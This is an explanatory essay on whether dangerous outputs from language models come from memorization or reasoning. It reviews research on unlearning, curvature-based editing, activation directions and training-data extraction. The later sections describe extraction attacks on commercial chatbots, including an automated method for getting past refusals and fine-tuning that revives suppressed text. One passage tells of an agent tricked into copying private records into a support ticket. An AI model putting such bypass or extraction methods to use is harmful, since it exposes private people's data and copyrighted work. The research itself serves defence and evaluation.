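# Does it matter whether a dangerous capability comes from memorization or reasoning?

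## Where a model's dangerous output comes from

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Some of what a model can produce is dangerous, such as a stranger's home address or technical help toward a weapon. The model may be reproducing text from a document that the developer used to build it, or it may have worked out something that no such document contained. Computer scientists and lawyers disagree about how much this difference matters, and the answer affects which safeguards developers should build and what the law should require of them.

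A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each of its internal units acts on the others. The model learns these numbers in training instead of having them written by a programmer. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as radiological images for a model meant to help doctors. Whatever the model keeps of a training document is stored as small adjustments to weights that it also uses for every other task, not as a separate copy.

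The prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it. It includes the user's question, sometimes a pasted document, and often instructions from the company that the user never sees. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then reinterpreted each clue to fit, while a model with one tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. The written steps give some evidence of how a model reached its answer, but they aren't a reliable record. Xiao and Zhu (2025) warn in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* that the model's internal computation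 may have already determined the answer by the first few words of the chain.

### Recall, inference and retrieval

A model asked what day of the week 4 July 1976 fell on can answer "Sunday" by recall, that is, from text or facts stored in its weights. The date was the bicentennial of the United States, and many articles and memoirs mention that it was a Sunday.

Suppose instead that no text in its training named the day. The model could still work it out from a date it does know, such as Saturday, 4 July 2026. Each year moves a date forward by one weekday, and each leap day adds one more. The fifty years between the two dates include twelve leap days, so the weekday moves forward 62 places, or eight full weeks and six days. Six days before a Saturday is a Sunday. This is inference, which here means using stored knowledge, the prompt or both to derive an answer that no single training document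 states. (Engineers also use the word for running a trained model, which is an unrelated sense.) The model could also search the web, or read the day off a calendar that the user has pasted into the prompt. That is retrieval, where the answer comes from outside the weights. The user sees the same word each time and can't tell from it how the model got the answer.

A model can reach some answers in only one way. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) cites a test question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and a person who has never seen the term cannot reason their way to it. Reasoning can't produce phone numbers or street addresses either. They have to come from outside the model or from memorization, the encoding of specific training text in the weights so that the model can reproduce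 it word for word or nearly so. But a model can't recall the flaw in a program that someone finished writing an hour ago, so it has to find the flaw by reasoning.

In intermediate cases, whether a model recalls or reasons depends partly on the resources each requires. Xiao and Zhu describe memorization as looking back to patterns from training, and reasoning as working forward from general rules. Storing a fact takes up space in the weights, while deriving it takes computation when the model answers. They expect a model to use whichever method takes fewer resources, recalling common facts and reasoning through rare questions with several steps. If so, a model will tend to recall a celebrity's birthplace but infer an unknown person's home town from their posts about their commute.

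With retrieval, the model doesn't have to store the information because an outside database does. Retrieval is part of the system around the model, not the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this distinction with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other parts. So even if a developer removes a topic from the training text, a search tool can bring it back.

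### Personal data and hazardous knowledge

The distinction between recall and inference applies to both personal data and hazardous knowledge. Personal data is information about an identifiable person, whether someone stated it or a model inferred it. Hazardous knowledge is technical information that could help someone cause mass harm, mainly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model can recall or infer either kind, which gives four cases, each with a harmless everyday version.

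| | Recall | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal data** | A model gives a plumber's phone number, which the plumber's old website listed | A model names the city in a photo of a street corner that has no caption |
| **Hazardous knowledge** | A model repeats the warning on a bleach bottle against mixing bleach with ammonia | A model finds the bug in a short program that a student wrote that morning |

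When a model recalls personal data, the person the data describes suffers the harm. There may be no attacker. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a critique of privacy research on language models, lists innocent users as well as malicious ones among those who may see the leaked text. A deliberate attacker would use extraction, which means prompting the model until it reproduces specific training text. The leak can often be traced to one document, as with the plumber's website. But a model may produce a particular phone number even after its developer has removed every document that contained it, because of what the weights encode about other numbers. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes this point in discussing the limits of unlearning, the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen material.

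Inferred personal data also harms the person it describes, but somebody has to supply the photo or the posts, so a user with a purpose is nearly always involved, though the purpose need not be malicious. Mireshghallah and Li recount that in April 2025 people uploaded pictures of dim bars and random street corners to ChatGPT for fun, and it often named the place correctly. Inferred data doesn't come from any single document. Bogen and colleagues describe a person whose records a developer has removed entirely from the training data. When a user types in that person's address and demographic details, the model combines them with patterns from the records of similar people and infers the person's state of health.

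The victims of hazardous knowledge are members of the public whom the training text never mentions and who would not know to ask for the text to be removed. An attacker who relies on the model's recall lacks the knowledge and wants the model to supply it. Sometimes the knowledge can be traced to one source. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a single scientific paper on designing novel viruses, which a developer could leave out of the training data. A fact that appears in every chemistry textbook has no single source to leave out.

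An attacker who relies on inference wants a solution to a problem that nobody has written up, perhaps a flaw in one company's software. The attack harms the same people as one that relies on memorization, but it is harder to trace. Bogen and colleagues contrast the virus paper with the general idea of how to make a toxic molecule, which a model learns as a pattern across many texts. A developer can't remove that pattern by deleting one document, and deleting all of them would remove much of chemistry from the training data.

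A model's recall of personal data is the only case in which an identifiable victim can usually point to an identifiable source document. This may help explain why so much research has focused on it.

### What privacy research has looked at

Mireshghallah and Li sort privacy incidents by the role the model plays in them. A model acting as a data store reproduces training data. A model acting as an inference engine deduces a personal fact, such as age or location, from text or images that do not state it (attribute inference). A model acting as a search engine gathers facts scattered across the public web. Mireshghallah and Li show ChatGPT's "deep research" mode finding the name of a person's cat in a comment buried in the code of a web page, which matters because websites ask for pet names in password-recovery questions.

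In the remaining role, the model is an agent that can use tools and act with little supervision, and it may pass private material to someone who should not have it. In one case a malicious user tricked a coding agent with wide database privileges into reading private records and copying them into a support ticket. In the taxonomy's fifth type of incident, chats leak from the company that stores them, and the model plays no direct part. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found an open database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with over a million lines of logs that included chat histories.

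A model acting as a data store relies on recall, while one acting as an inference engine relies on inference. A model acting as a search engine relies on retrieval, and so mostly does an agent, since private material reaches it through the prompt or a connected tool. In practice these roles overlap. Solove (2025), a privacy-law scholar, uses the term "aggregation effect" to describe how many small pieces of personal data reveal more together than each would suggest. A model that collects such pieces from the web is also well placed to infer what they reveal together. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, divide the risks differently, into those from training data, those from the systems around models, and those from malicious use of models' reasoning. They agree, however, that the newer risks do not stem from sensitive training data.

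Most research has studied the older types. Mireshghallah and Li collected papers from eight leading conferences in machine learning, language processing and security between 2016 and 2025, and used a language model to identify and classify those on AI privacy. Of these 1,322 papers, 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data and 43.6% with protecting chats from exposure. The rest covered the other three types: attribute inference (5.8%), leakage through agents (2.0%) and aggregation by search (0.2%).

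These figures measure research attention rather than harm, and the method skews them somewhat. The count begins in 2016, years before a chatbot could infer a stranger's location from a few posts. The classification also puts "attribute inference attacks" under leakage of training data, presumably because older security papers use that phrase for recovering a hidden field of a training record. Still, these choices probably don't account for the whole imbalance. The three neglected types made up 4.4% of papers at machine-learning conferences, compared with 13.4% at security conferences and 20% at language-processing conferences. Mireshghallah and Li suspect that researchers choose problems that suit the techniques they already have, such as encryption that lets a server process text without decrypting it.

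In the talk *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, Mireshghallah went further and said that once models act as agents, the privacy problem is no longer that they repeat what they memorized in pretraining. The paper is more careful. It plays down word-for-word leakage from pretraining but treats leakage from fine-tuning, where a model goes over a small and often private dataset several times, as a real danger.

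### Does the source matter?

One answer is that the source determines which protection can work. Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that people tend to conflate as "unlearning". Removal takes material out of the training data, and doing this dependably means training a new model without it. Suppression tries to keep certain outputs from appearing, for example with a filter between model and user. Removal can deal with the plumber's web page but not with the ability to recognize a city from a street corner, because no page contains that ability. Suppression can be aimed at both, but it is never completely reliable.

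In one copyright example, the developers of the image generator CommonCanvas trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, but it draws a recognizable Mickey Mouse because those images include people's own photographs of the character. The example is imperfect because the developers excluded only unlicensed pictures of Mickey, not every picture of him. It still shows that removing a list of documents can easily leave in the content a developer wants to remove. The argument is weaker for developers who rely only on output filters, because they need to know what to block but can often ignore where it came from.

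Solove argues that the effect on the person is what counts. From the individual's standpoint, he writes, "it doesn't matter whether data was gathered or generated". The American retailer Target once built an algorithm that identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls. A man complained that the company was sending his teenage daughter advertisements for baby goods, and then learned that she was pregnant. He would have learned the same thing if a clinic had leaked her records.

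Developers apply a similar test to weapons risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. They were concerned with what a novice could achieve with the model's help, whether that help came from memorization or reasoning.

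But Solove also gives reasons to keep the distinction. People can decide not to disclose a fact, but they can't foresee which innocuous detail will reveal it. Most privacy laws let them correct the data a company has collected but give them little protection against the conclusions it draws. People are therefore less able to defend themselves against inference, even when the harm is the same. Solove would reply that this is a flaw in the law that lawmakers should fix.

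Others doubt that memorization and reasoning are separate sources. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* tests models on chess because early positions are well studied, so a player can recall good moves, while new positions later in the game require more than recall. But no particular move marks the boundary. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain kind and another that has seen 10,000. The first may need real multi-step reasoning to solve its fourth problem, while the second can solve its 10,001st by something closer to muscle memory. The same question can therefore require reasoning from one model and hardly any from another. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes memorization as "deeply intertwined" with generalization, and *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition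 and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) argues that models can operate anywhere on a spectrum between the two.

If that is right, it would be better to ask how far a dangerous answer depends on any particular document than whether it comes from memory or reasoning. Some cases are still clear. The plumber's number is close to the memory end of the continuum and the student's bug is close to the reasoning end, and a safeguard that suits the number may be useless against someone looking for the bug. It is harder to classify cases such as a laboratory procedure that a model pieces together from fragments of many papers, none of which contains the whole. How common such cases are depends on what happens inside the model.

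## Whether memory and reasoning are separate inside a model

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that removing memorization would make a model less accurate, because a model often can't handle rare cases well unless it memorizes them. If so, memorization isn't just a by-product of careless training that developers could remove while keeping the reasoning.

### Why rare cases call for memorization

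Feldman's argument concerns classifiers, models that attach labels such as "bird" to images. Photographs of birds fall into many small groups, for example one species seen from below in poor light. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. In a training set of n photographs, some groups will appear exactly once. If such a group makes up about one in n of all photographs, more of its members will probably turn up later, and a model that has memorized the label of the first will tend to get the others right. If the group is far rarer, memorizing the label gains almost nothing. The training algorithm can't tell from a single example how common its group is, so it has to memorize the useless examples along with the useful ones.

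Feldman measures memorization of a label by taking the probability that the model gives the label after training on the full dataset and subtracting the probability that it does so after training without that one example. A score near 1 means the answer depends on that example. Computing the score for a large language model would require retraining it for every document in question.

Feldman also estimates how much a model's error rises if it doesn't memorize. In a long-tailed case with 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. The best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a model that failed to fit those examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang,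 2020) confirmed the theory for image classifiers and that later researchers found support for it in language tasks.

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) point out that the texts language models memorize word for word are neither rare nor mislabelled. Feldman's theory is therefore a better explanation of why a model stores an unusual fact than of why it can recite a famous speech.

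Models can also reason from rare examples they have memorized. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained small networks to add up the values of three pictured digits, and mixed in unfamiliar characters that each appeared only once. Networks that had memorized these characters could handle new sums containing two of them. Networks did much worse if a training penalty had kept them from memorizing, or if their design did not let them process each picture separately. Similarly, a model may be unable to infer a whole laboratory procedure from fragments in many papers unless it has memorized those fragments.

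### Measuring how much a model stores

A model that correctly gives the 31 digits of 2 to the power of 100 may have memorized them or calculated them. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses compression to separate these possibilities. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode the text with the model's help. A text to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. The paper compares the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data. The bits that the trained model saves beyond the reference model are "unintended memorization", and the rest of what it has learned about the text is generalization.

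A reference model that has never seen a particular phone number of ten random digits can only guess it, with a one in ten billion chance of being right, so the number takes about 33 bits to encode. If the trained model predicts the number with near certainty, it has memorized about 33 bits. For the power of 2, a reference model that can do the calculation already predicts the answer, so almost nothing counts as memorization.

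Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorize by training small models on strings of random symbols. These strings have no pattern to learn, so anything a model retains is memorized. The amount rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight. Doubling the bits used to store each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with random labels that gave about 0.78 bits per parameter.

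Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text filled about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly 1/2,000 of that text. It can't have memorized most of the text, but it would have ample room for one person's address or one hazardous page.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized until they ran out of capacity and then began to generalize. When the training text was large enough and had no duplicates, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen. Morris and colleagues conclude that generalization explains these completions, so a word-for-word match does not prove memorization.

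The measure applies to single texts, so in principle an evaluator could use it on one dangerous answer. But the result depends on the reference model. In the experiments on real text, the reference model had trained on a larger collection that included the same passages. If both models had memorized a passage, the measure would count that memorization as generalization.

### Editing out memorized text

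Researchers at the AI company Goodfire looked for a difference between memorization and reasoning in a model's weights. They started from the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Moving a trained model's weights in some direction means raising some and lowering others in fixed proportions, and curvature describes how sharply the loss rises in that direction. For a single memorized passage, the curvature is usually high because a small change to the relevant weights spoils the exact wording.

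Averaging over many texts reverses the pattern. If a nudge raises the loss by 5 on one memorized passage and has no effect on 9,999 other texts, the average loss rises by only 0.0005. A nudge that disturbs something every text relies on, such as basic grammar, might raise the loss on each text by only 0.1, but the average also rises by 0.1, which is 200 times as much. Across a whole dataset, memorized passages therefore depend on low-curvature directions, while shared abilities depend on more curved ones.

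Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this to edit OLMo-2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters and public training data. They ran about 20 million words and word pieces through the model and recorded, at each weight matrix they planned to analyse, the signals going in and the gradients coming back, which show how changes in the matrix's output would affect the loss. They used these records and a standard approximation to estimate curvature, then rewrote each matrix as a sum of components ranked by curvature. They kept the top components, which together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. The final edit changed two matrices in each of three layers. They used known memorized passages to choose the layers, but the edit itself needed no list of passages to forget.

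The edit reduced the share of memorized passages that the model could continue word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. For historical quotations, which were not used to tune the edit, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit weakened other abilities by very different amounts. In a closed-book test the model has to answer from its weights, while in an open-book test the prompt includes the relevant source text.

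| Type of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Closed-book factual questions | 74–86% |
| Open-book factual questions | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Some logic scores even rose, including accuracy on expressions built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", which went from 76.4% to 81.2%. Curvature may not be essential to the method, since a cruder edit that ranked components by their size in the matrix suppressed recitation almost as well in this model.

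### Why facts and arithmetic fall in between

A model has to store a specific fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", but the fact isn't tied to any one wording. After the edit, accuracy on a set of trivia questions fell from 78.0% to 64.8%. When the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page, accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 72.0%. The model could still find and use a fact on the page but had lost some of the facts in its weights.

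Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It changed by a few points at most for countries' largest cities, but fell by 78% of its original level for companies' chief executives. Presumably a common fact helps the model predict so many texts that the weights storing it look like part of a shared ability. If so, a textbook chemistry fact that a model simply recalls could look more like a general skill than like memorization.

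Arithmetic is harder to explain. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 and 160 sheep, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

One explanation is that the model had memorized parts of arithmetic. In Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Merullo and colleagues compare this to people's reliance on multiplication tables. They also acknowledge that the model may instead have a precise and sophisticated method for calculating that few texts require. Low curvature shows that weights are narrowly used, and a specialized skill can be as narrowly used as a stored answer. A model that could reason about an obscure piece of software, using weights that did little else, might therefore appear to be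 reciting.

### Memorization that relies on reasoning

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Reason to Rote* that memorization can depend on the same steps as reasoning, though Goodfire's edit might suggest that it sits in its own part of the model. They trained small language models on four-digit sums, 5% of which had wrong answers. A model could learn those wrong answers only by memorizing them.

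Early in training, the model solved even these problems correctly, though it had never seen the right answers. Later it memorized the wrong answers but still added correctly on new problems. Du and colleagues then decoded answers from its intermediate layers. Partway through the model, the first digit was correct about 50% of the time and matched the memorized wrong answer about 10% of the time. One layer later, the wrong digit had almost completely replaced the right one.

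The changes behind this were small. The model had learned to answer 6108 for 3536 + 4028, when the correct sum is 7564. One neuron normally responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, but for this problem its activity fell from 2.07 to 0.18. Its general pattern of response stayed largely the same.

A second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To reason out the answer, a model must first identify the mentor, Drew. It could memorize a wrong answer without this step. Yet when Du and colleagues erased the traces of such intermediate names from its internal state, the model also became worse at producing the memorized wrong answers. So an evaluator who finds that a model worked out an intermediate step can't conclude that its final answer came from reasoning.

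These models were tiny, and a wrong sum is unlike a paragraph of prose, but there is similar evidence for natural text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found that memorized passages become "mechanistically entangled" with general language abilities, which makes them hard to remove afterwards. They propose setting aside particular neurons for repeated passages during training. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), a memorized paragraph has no single location in a model, because many words in the prompt help to trigger it and general language ability fills the gaps. This is compatible with Goodfire's result, since Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed any memory and expect that some would resurface after further training.

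### A single direction for reasoning

Another way to separate recall from reasoning is to look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses activations recorded just before a model began to answer. It takes the average for questions that call for reasoning, such as arithmetic problems, and subtracts the average for questions that call for memory, such as naming the capital of the United States. The difference is a direction, and the position of a question's activations along it separated the two types of question in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

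The separation was gradual. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each exam question required. In one model, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean an identical order) with the questions' positions along the direction. Programming problems fell near the middle.

Hong and colleagues also changed the activations while models were answering. Pushing Gemma2-9B toward reasoning raised its accuracy on reasoning questions from 29.2% to 44.7%, and pushing it the other way raised its accuracy on memory questions from 37.5% to 50.1%. Most of the other gains were under three points. Still, this is better evidence than the separation alone because it suggests that the direction affects how a model answers.

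However, the labels describe the questions, not how the model answered them. A model may recall the solution to a mathematics problem it saw in training, and Hong and colleagues suspected this was why some reasoning questions fell on the memory side.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) re-examined the idea with a much smaller model and 400 questions, half mathematical and half factual. One direction again separated the two groups almost perfectly. But a simple classifier that used only the words in the questions sorted them correctly 96% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect vocabulary and subject matter.

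Nabi then examined a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. A direction still separated the groups, but it had changed. The average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A developer using such a direction to monitor a model would have to recheck it after further training.

### Judging a single answer

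The curvature method also looks less dependable under closer study. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, calculated a version of it exactly, layer by layer, for a small image classifier that had memorized 500 images of random noise. In the first layer, keeping only the 45 most curved directions preserved nearly all the accuracy on real images, while accuracy on the noise fell below 30%. In the last layer, no choice of directions separated performance on real images from performance on the noise. In another test, with mislabelled photographs, the separation across the whole network broke down when the data used to calculate curvature included the mislabelled examples. Bernstein and colleagues note that their method can't make a model forget one chosen example.

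*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a related limit for image generators. Curvature measured with respect to the image, rather than the weights, showed when a model as a whole had started memorizing, but not how often it copied a particular picture.

The evidence so far, from models of up to 9 billion parameters, supports only a difference of degree between tasks. Reciting a passage depends far more on narrowly used weights than solving a logic puzzle does. But an evaluator who gets a dangerous answer about a toxin needs to know whether that particular answer depended on a stored passage, and none of these methods can yet reliably tell them.

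## How memorized text is extracted

Researchers can also look for memorization from outside a model, by testing whether it reproduces a passage it was trained on.

### The standard test

Evaluators take a passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training data and prompt the model with the first 50, or about 38 English words. If the model produces the next 50 exactly, the passage counts as extracted. Researchers call this discoverable extraction.

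In the usual extraction test, the model always picks the most likely next token, so it gives the same answer every time and each passage either passes or fails. Chatbots normally pick at random among the likely tokens, favouring the likelier ones. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods on a passage from *The Great Gatsby* in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. The passage fails the usual test on Meta's Llama 1 13B because the model's most likely continuation differs slightly from the book. With random sampling, the model produces the exact text with probability 0.1431, or about once in seven tries.

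Probabilistic extraction measures the probability that a model produces a given passage, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the model produces the whole passage about 61% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it does so about 0.5% of the time. An evaluator who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate this in one pass over the passage, without generating any text.

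If one query yields the target with probability p, then n independent queries all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, this is about 63% after 100 queries and 90% after 230. For the *Gatsby* passage, 20 queries are enough for a 95% chance. A passage judged safe by the usual test can still be extracted with a couple of dozen queries.

Under the formula, an extraction succeeds if the target appears anywhere among the outputs. An evaluator who already has the text will recognize it, but someone looking for a stranger's phone number may get 100 different numbers and not know which is right, unless the model gives the real one more often than the others.

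Exact matching also misses some leaks. A leaked address does just as much harm if the model writes "St." instead of "Street". But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token passage, and estimating their combined probability by repeated sampling can take about 100,000 samples. Cooper and colleagues instead adapted beam search, which extends several continuations at once and keeps only the most likely ones at each step. They then added up the probabilities of the final continuations that were close to the original. This total is a lower bound on the true risk, and computing it takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

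When small differences from the original text were allowed, the share of Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some passages, the probability of extraction rose from zero to more than 0.85.

### Ruling out predictable text

A model can also complete a passage it has never seen if the wording is predictable enough. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compared training passages with similar passages the model could not have memorized. They gave OLMo 2 the openings of 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before its training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated after it.

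When the model had to produce only the next 10 tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of training passages and about 1.84% of unseen passages. Ordinary predictability could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% for training passages and close to zero for unseen ones.

Morris and colleagues concluded that a word-for-word match does not prove memorization. Cooper and colleagues agree that a match alone isn't enough, but they reject the further conclusion that extraction is unreliable evidence. If a model gives a training passage a far higher probability than it gives any comparable unseen text, the predictability of the text doesn't explain the difference. They also object that some passages treated as unseen in such studies may have had near-copies in the training data.

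The same comparison can reveal memorized text that nobody could realistically extract. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a book by the same author published after the model's training cutoff. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of the novel was in passages that the model would almost certainly reproduce word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage that the model generates with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for memorized text that can be obtained in a realistic number of attempts.

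### Extraction from commercial chatbots

Carlini and colleagues first showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that prompts alone could make a language model reproduce its training text. They recovered text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's contact details.

Chatbots are harder to test because their developers train them to answer requests, not to continue whatever text they receive. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got around this with simple, repetitive prompts unrelated to the text ChatGPT then produced. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr's team counted an output as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a large collection of text like that used in pretraining. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

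In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract whole books from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening words of a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue, without supplying any more of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a known automated method for getting past refusals. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

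| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The table shouldn't be read as a ranking of the models by risk, since each ran with different settings and the figures come from single runs. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because of its safeguards. The model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, and that refusal is weak evidence of how much of the rest is in its weights.

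*Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to extract. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that, according to earlier work, a Llama model had heavily memorized, but most of their experiments on copyrighted books still recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. None of the models could properly continue the opening of *The Duchess War*. They also failed on *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, which the researchers included as a check because it came out after all four models' training cutoffs.

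Given the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the book's characters and similar events but in different words. Ahmed and colleagues did not count this as extraction, which is right for measuring copied text. For hazardous knowledge, though, the content matters more than the wording, and a model that paraphrased a dangerous procedure would score zero on the same test.

### Fine-tuning can bring text back

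A chatbot that refuses to recite a text may still have it stored. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on novels by Haruki Murakami to turn plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from other authors' books and generated 100 versions of each excerpt. Their main score is the share of a book's words that fall within a match of at least five words in any of these versions.

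Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after its training as a chatbot, so Liu and colleagues could measure the score at each stage. Before chatbot training, the model scored as high as 92% on the books tested. Chatbot training cut the scores to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami's writing raised them to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Among fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest scores were 85–90%, and the longest passage reproduced word for word exceeded 460 words.

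The Murakami novels did not contain the other authors' text, so any memorized passages must have come from earlier training. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories worked much less well. Liu and colleagues think Woolf's novels worked better than the machine-written stories because the models had probably seen them in pretraining, and training on familiar text restores a model's access to what it has stored.

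Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the main score is invalid. Its five-word threshold is far below the roughly 37 words that extraction researchers normally require. The summaries are about half as long as the excerpts and keep the events in order. If a summary mentions two cups, a table and a kettle, a capable model may well write "two cups on the table" without having memorized the book. In 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, the score was between 20% and 51% even though no output matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words.

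Liu and colleagues tried to estimate how high the score would be by chance by comparing each book with text that the models had generated for a different book. The average was 11.1%. When they compared each book with text generated for that same book, the average was 35.2% after fine-tuning on the same author and 48.5% after fine-tuning on a different author. But this doesn't answer the objection about summaries, because a summary of a different book doesn't supply the right names and events. A better check would be to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, as Cooper suggests.

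The lengths of the matches are more informative. In the experiments across authors, 76.6% of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more, or roughly 3% of the text of an average book. But with GPT-4o, runs of 50 or more words covered 68.9% of the children's novel *Coraline*. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine and that fine-tuning can bring out memorized text, as earlier researchers had shown by recovering pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT. So fine-tuning does revive memorized text, sometimes extensively, but the average scores probably overstate how much.

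Extracting text this way was also expensive. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500. The researchers needed the books themselves to write the summaries, and someone seeking a private medical record would rarely have a detailed summary of it to start from.

### What raises the risk

Carlini and colleagues later showed that text is easier to extract the more often it appears in the training data and the larger the model is. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.70 between their score and the number of ratings a book has on the review site Goodreads, which is a rough measure of how widely people quote and copy the book.

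Models can memorize text from copies that are not identical. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes research in which models assembled memorized text from partly overlapping fragments. Removing exact duplicates from the training data therefore leaves some repetition. The paper also cites evidence that models are more likely to memorize text that appears late in training.

Fine-tuning is the last stage of training and often repeats a small dataset many times. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied its effects using student essays, invented job applications and clinical cases. The paper tested whether a model could supply a personal detail when the prompt no longer contained it. In the clinical cases, the model had to give a patient's diagnosis from an identification code alone.

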